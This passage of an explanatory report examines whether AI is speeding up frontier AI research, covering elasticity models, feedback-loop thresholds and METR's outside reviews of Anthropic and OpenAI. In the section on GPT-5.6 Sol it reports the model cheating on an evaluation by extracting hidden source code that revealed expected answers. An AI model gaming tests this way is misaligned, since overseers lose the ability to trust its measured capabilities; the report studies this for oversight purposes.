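Doubling researchers' output also doesn't double research effort if their computing power stays the same. Researchers could partly compensate by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. How much this helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Extra labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is.

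This table shows how much research effort would rise if labour increased and compute stayed fixed, in an illustrative case where the two start out equally important.

| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 4-fold | Labour rises 10-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 4.3 times | No limit |

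The value of σ makes little difference if labour doubles, but it matters much more for a company that could run the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should therefore have used far more compute per employee, so the size of the increase indicates σ. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

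Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace compute. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and these become more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

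The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over time, the assumption could distort both estimates. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes how many large experiments a company could run each year.

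Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the company's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. One of Whitfill and Wu's checks also weakens their first result. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line.

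Compute may also limit how much a new algorithm helps. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models with and without important innovations from 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient over those years. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for gains of less than 100 times. Their experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from innovations that help more as training compute grows. A company with a fixed amount of compute might therefore gain less from a new algorithm than past progress suggests.

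It might also struggle to find the algorithm. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If developers expected a shortage, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories do now.

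### Easy optimisations run out

Many models of AI research treat AI as either making people faster or replacing them outright. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose something in between. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the upper branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is:

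apples left = h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−a)

Here h is the share of apples the robot can reach, a is the amount of picking people have done, and b is the amount the robot has done, both adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. The robot's work appears only in the first term, so it can't reduce the second.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. People have already picked half the apples at every height, leaving 20 low ones and 30 high ones. The robot soon picks the 20 low ones, and running it again picks no more. If people pick half of what is left each year, they will have 15 apples left a year later, instead of the 25 they would have had without the robot. They are further ahead, but they still pick half the remaining apples each year, as they did before.

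In this model, progress therefore jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to its old rate. Some evidence fits this. The gains of METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code for training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, including adjusted settings and even a different random seed. Together, these improved training time by about 11%.

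People have made deeper contributions to similar code. In October 2024, a contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model during training. Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. Two improvements credited to AI in the same contest cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

The size of the jump agents can produce is uncertain. For agents as of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

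The model also leaves out a lot. It covers only agents that work alone, whereas METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to find. If companies release better AI models every few months, a series of jumps may look much like steady, faster progress. The pace would then depend on how quickly the agents' reach grows and how many useful improvements each increase adds.

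### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations in a model of a feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and so leads to even better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without growth in staff or computing power.

The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If Y = X^0.5, for example, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is 0.5, because increasing X by 1% increases Y by about 0.5%. Acceleration is self-sustaining when:

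(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

If the product is 1.2, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 1.2% gain and then a larger one, while at 0.8 each further gain is smaller than the last.

The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's model, it equals λ/β. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. Their figure for research effort includes growth in staff and experimental compute but not the recent surge in computing power for coding agents, partly because nobody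 outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

They use 6.5 for how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so each additional point multiplies capability by the same factor. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points. They derive this figure from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

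The middle term is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it. Given the other two values, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for acceleration to sustain itself. This means a model that scores one ECI point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

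Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. They then take the 4-fold gain from Anthropic's staff poll at face value, although they think it is very likely too high. If every point contributed equally, the gain per point was:

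ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

This is well below 15%. Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over 16 points to meet the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about that size in October 2026, but they were using a newer model, so the gain is probably spread over more than 16 points.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

The threshold of 0.15 depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates of this vary widely. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that several other estimates are also between threefold and fourfold a year.

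Other estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of 10-fold a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That figure covers improvements throughout a model's development, not just the initial training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. But it tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, including levels that other models have already reached. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can copy what worked.

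The following calculations are not in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. If efficiency grows faster, at 10-fold a year, and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 0.07, and the 4-fold gain is large enough to meet it. If staff overstated their gain and it was really 2-fold, the gain per point is ln(2)/16, or about 4%, which is below the threshold at either rate of efficiency growth.

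But growth of 10-fold a year doesn't fit well with the value of 6.5. With both figures, better algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points a year, as fast as frontier scores have risen since 2024. Training compute would then have contributed nothing, even though it has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. If algorithms and compute together explain the 15 points, capability's response to efficiency is about 3.9 rather than 6.5, the threshold rises to about 0.12, and the 4-fold gain again falls short.

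The poll also recorded only what staff believed about their own output, but total research effort also includes compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. In their framework, if a company spends efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. With a share of one third, quadrupling output per person multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

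| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Threshold of 0.15 (efficiency grows 3-fold a year) | Threshold of 0.07 (efficiency grows 10-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, taking the poll literally | 9% | Fails | Passes |
| 2-fold | 4% | Fails | Fails |
| 1.6-fold, if labour is a third of research effort | 3% | Fails | Fails |

An average over 16 points could still hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If research effort rose from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last six points, the recent gain per point would be ln(4/1.5)/6, or 0.16, just above the stricter threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response probably is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The poll also concerned Mythos Preview, but the 16 points separate two other models. The calculation is some evidence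 that acceleration has not been self-sustaining on average since early 2025, but weak evidence about the latest models.

### A faster pace without self-sustaining acceleration

A company can fall short of this threshold and still have a research multiplier well above 1. With a gain of 9% per ECI point and the original values for the other terms, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, then 0.18%, and so on. These add up to about 2.3%:

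1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3

If staff and experimental compute kept growing as before, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. If the gain over the 16 points were 2-fold, the product would be 0.28 and the multiplier 1.4. These figures are only illustrations, because they assume constant elasticities and leave out how larger training runs make AI more useful in research. Progress in the models themselves would also speed up less than progress in algorithmic efficiency, since much of it comes from training compute.

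This pace would last longer than the one in the earlier example, where AI doubled productivity once, because here AI keeps getting more useful as it improves. But it depends on continued growth in staff and compute, and progress would slow if that growth stopped.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws a similar distinction using a different model, which compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, a small gain grows from one generation of models to the next, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person.

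In Burtsev's model, spending more on staff or compute can speed up progress without changing this ratio. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, partly because it takes time to build the next model. The steeper trend in Anthropic's scores therefore doesn't show whether the feedback can sustain itself. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the ratio for the whole industry can exceed 1 even when it is below 1 at every company, so looking at one company wouldn't be enough.

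### A second calibration

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, finds self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests. The model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute, rather than combining them in a single capability score.

The cost of running AI and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve quickly enough. If AI gets cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, people still have to do the rest, which holds up research. If it takes on new tasks but gets no cheaper, a company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

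Tadepalli estimates one ratio for the range of tasks and another for the cost of running AI. A ratio must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The ratio for the range of tasks is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It is based mainly on the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how research work is divided between short and long tasks. The ratio for the cost of running AI is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold.

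When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. This result depends on which ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The model also leaves out experimental compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth, a shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration even when both ratios are above 1.

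The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty here too. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project rely more on judgement to fill gaps in the data. They focus on a milestone they call the Automated Coder, which their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

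The forecasters' model assumes that the share of coding tasks done by AI follows an S-shaped curve. While the milestone is still far away, this makes the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) double at fairly regular intervals. For example, an uplift of 1.8 would grow to 2.6 after one doubling and 4.2 after two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses estimates of current uplift and AI revenue to calculate how much more training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, the milestone requires.

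At the start of 2026, the model's median uplift was 1.8, meaning that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many workers. Extra workers partly duplicate each other's efforts, so the model takes the square root of this figure to get the equivalent speedup per worker, which is about 1.3 times. Overall progress speeds up by less than that because it also depends on compute. According to Kwa, the project combines labour and compute in roughly the way that a σ of 1 implies, so neither ever becomes an absolute limit.

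The project's later figure of about 1.7 for overall progress is much higher, but it is based on METR's findings at Anthropic, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The earlier figure of 1.8 also depends on what forecasters believed about current uplift. If people overestimate how much AI helps them, a forecast based on their estimates will put the Automated Coder too early.

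## What outside reviewers have been able to check

Outsiders often have only a company's word for its figures. They can judge a figure better if the company publishes its method, and better still if an independent reviewer can examine the internal records behind it. The strongest check is replication, in which a separate group repeats the measurement and gets the same result, but none of the main figures has been replicated.

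| Figure | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| AI generates 75% of new code at Google | Google's statement only |
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Anthropic defines what it counts, and METR has seen records of the company's code |
| OpenAI uses 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI gives a short account of its methods |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic describes its method, and the rating scale is public |
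| Anthropic staff produce about 4 times as much with AI | Anthropic has published the question and the possible answers |
| Scores of Anthropic's models are rising 1.9 times as fast as before | METR estimated this from internal scores |

Outsiders often can't repeat a measurement from its published method alone. Anyone can read the question in Anthropic's staff poll, but outsiders would need the 130 individual answers to tell whether a few enthusiasts raised the average. They can fit their own trend to the scores METR published in November, but they can't test models Anthropic hasn't released. Figures that others can repeat may be less relevant. Epoch AI's study of Codex uses public pull requests, so another group could redo it, but it covers work on a single coding tool.

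METR is the main reviewer with access to internal records. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. One section argued that these models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR set out its objections in May in two versions of a review, the later of which is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

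Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, where automated research could be dangerous. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

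The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

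But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but counted them as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

The coarse answer options are a bigger problem than the miscount. Someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at 1% would both have chosen "unlikely". So even if all 16 people had chosen "unlikely" and were right, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

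METR also doubted that staff could estimate this chance well, because its own trials had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted estimates of what a model could do with better tools when respondents hadn't used the model much.

Several features of the survey could have made the answers more reassuring. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to a decision on whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level in its safety policy. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some people had misread the question in each direction, the follow-up would have corrected only the mistakes that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong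 pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR rated the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, but the sample size still matters if opinions vary. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

### Acceleration without full automation

Some of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. For example, METR objected that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other sciences. METR thinks AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of AI with human experts in each field.

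The other objection is more relevant to the speed of AI research. Anthropic treated the lack of full automation as enough to make the risk low. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. If those tasks took 80% of researchers' time, automating them could make researchers up to 5 times as fast, provided they had enough computing power. Even if all 16 employees had been certain that Opus 4.6 would not replace a researcher, their answers would have shown very little about how much it was speeding up Anthropic's existing researchers.

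### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think Anthropic's report contained enough evidence to show it. Anthropic had privately shown METR some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, its scores on the capabilities index and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. These made METR think the risk was lower, but it still needed to rely on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

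A reviewer judging a model that a company uses only internally would have no evidence from public use, and so would depend much more on the company's own evidence. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information about Opus 4.6, and might have considered some of the problems serious enough to reject the conclusion.

The two versions of the review differ in only a few points. In the original, whose summary METR published in its announcement, METR lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It lists as a minor issue that Anthropic's report slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements staff were asked to imagine. METR removed both issues from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them. Both versions have the same conclusion and the same objections to the survey's design and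 to the overall argument. METR recommends the original to readers because it assesses what Anthropic actually wrote.

Some of these findings required access to the survey questions and Anthropic's answers. An outsider with only the published report couldn't have known about the missing answer or the label on the table. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it requested no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

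### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. METR also received a guide to setting up Codex for outside testing and OpenAI's updated answers to some questions about risk. This was good access for testing what the model could do, but in its account METR does not mention records of how OpenAI's researchers used the model or how much faster they worked.

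METR's main test, which was meant to measure the model's time horizon, went badly because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

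METR considered none of these numbers robust. It based its conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. The conclusion seems reasonable, and it fits the later test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the model made no novel contribution. But METR inferred it from the usual pace of progress, so the same reasoning would be less reliable for a model that broke the trend.

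OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

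Outside reviewers depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including the latest, on Claude Opus 5.5. The other three, produced without company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

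METR's November investigation of Anthropic went much further than testing a model. According to a summary quoted by Zvi, the data METR received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, and Anthropic's attribution of progress to particular staff. METR could also see counts of code and pull requests, spending on AI agents, staff surveys by team, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to share.

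This access mattered because METR's understanding of what might limit further progress changed several times as it received more detail. Even with all this information, members of METR's team disagreed on some points, according to NDTV.

Anthropic could redact anything from the roughly 100-page report in exchange for giving METR access. METR could still disclose how much access it had and which findings depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning behind those findings.

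Some outside reviews involve less secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents might run outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem to find it harder to disclose how they are speeding up their research than how they are controlling their agents, probably because details of the speedup would help their competitors.

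### The records an auditor would need

An auditor would need records that help separate AI's effect from growth in staff and compute. Suppose a company runs three times as many experiments as a year earlier and its research staff has grown by half, so each person is running twice as many. If the computing power for experiments has also tripled, that may explain the whole increase, because researchers may previously have had to wait for chips.

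Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending relatively easily. The distribution of compute would show whether new chips went to experiments, final training runs or running agents. A record of how researchers divide their time would take somewhat more work to set up, but it would come closest to measuring p in Amdahl's law directly, especially if it began before staff adopted agents.

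Randomised comparisons of people and AI need the most effort of the metrics that bear on speed, but they are the only ones that supply a real counterfactual. The summary of the data METR got from Anthropic mentions neither such trials nor records of how researchers spend their time, so METR had to judge AI's share of the acceleration from other evidence.

Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together because each can be misleading on its own. A falling headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that a company is short of money. If compute per researcher and the share of spending on agents rose at the same time, replacement would be the more likely explanation. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute from public sources without a company's permission. They could also build time-tracking software and design better surveys for companies to use.

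These metrics cover oversight as well as speed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and what permissions it has. They also want companies to check afterward whether reviewers caught the errors AI introduced. This check takes the most effort, but it would also help auditors measure speed. A team that ships work twice as fast but later has to redo a third of it has gained much less than it recorded.

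Cunningham and colleagues ask for less information, chosen to fill the largest gaps in their model of self-sustaining acceleration. They want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, and how each company divides its research spending between people, data, experimental compute and running AI for research. They also want direct measures of how much AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

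Figures for efficiency growth would help because published estimates differ enough to change whether acceleration looks self-sustaining. Spending figures would replace guesses such as the fixed ratio of research compute to training compute that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

The share of advances made by AI depends on how a company counts them, even though it sounds like the most direct of the three measures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a person contributed Muon, which cut training time by 21%, and AI agents received credit for improvements of about 1.2% and 0.9%. If these were the only three advances, AI would have made two thirds of them by number but less than a tenth by size. Someone would also have to decide who gets credit when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work. Anthropic found this difficult when it followed up its staff's claims about Mythos Preview.

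### Why companies withhold them

In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic made the redactions because the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

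The second reason is strongest for technical details, because a competitor could copy a particular use of agents that had doubled a research team's speed. It is much weaker for totals, such as how many researchers Anthropic employs or how much of its budget goes on agents. Those figures would give a rival some commercial insight but no method for training a better model. The growth of algorithmic efficiency falls in between, since rivals could infer from an unusually high number that there was something worth looking for.

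Commercial interests may also affect what a company discloses. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. Evidence that its models were improving unusually fast might attract investors but also regulators, so it's unclear whether a selective account would overstate or understate the pace. Time records are also harder to share because they can expose individual employees, and Chan and colleagues accept privacy as a reason to restrict who sees some metrics.

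### Confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up systems for companies to report confidentially, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They think the best candidates for this are the distribution of compute, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls.

Industry totals would only partly protect individual companies, because with so few frontier developers, a company could subtract its own figures from a total and learn a good deal about its rivals. Totals could also hide the most important case, in which AI speeds up research at one company far more than at the others. If four companies reported research multipliers of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the average would be 1.5, the same as if all four had reported 1.5. A government office or auditor would therefore need to see each company's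 figures, even if the public saw only a summary.

METR has proposed a way to work with developers to assess how much automation accelerates their progress, along with their models' alignment and the controls on their agents. A permanent arrangement would make comparisons over time easier. But METR employs some of the main researchers on this subject, including two of the economists behind the data requests, and it supported that project financially. If it were the only group with access to companies' records, its mistakes could go unnoticed. A second group working from the same records could catch them without the company having to publish anything.

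Zvi would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would get around the company's veto, but it couldn't produce time records or trial results that Anthropic never collected.

### Pledges and requirements

OpenAI has argued that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It said it would continue to publish such information "even without such a requirement", which suggests it didn't think any law already required it to. It also reserved the right to protect security and proprietary information. Such a requirement would not necessarily produce comparable figures. OpenAI could report agent-workdays and Anthropic the share of work that Claude leads, and readers couldn't work out a multiplier from either.

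The federal government has mostly left the matter to the companies. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that leading AI companies host outside evaluators permanently, and named METR as a suitable one. Anthropic made this part of its commitment to pacing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Such evaluators could watch how researchers use agents and ask a company to start collecting data it lacks. How much the public learned would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed to publish, as METR's redacted report showed.

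Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of its risk reports. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it. METR later reviewed the August report's section on automated research.

By early November, METR's assessment was the most detailed outside check on whether AI was speeding up a frontier developer's research, but it covered only Anthropic. McCandlish said the assessment began before the September pledge and was separate from it, so the assessment doesn't show whether the pledge is working.
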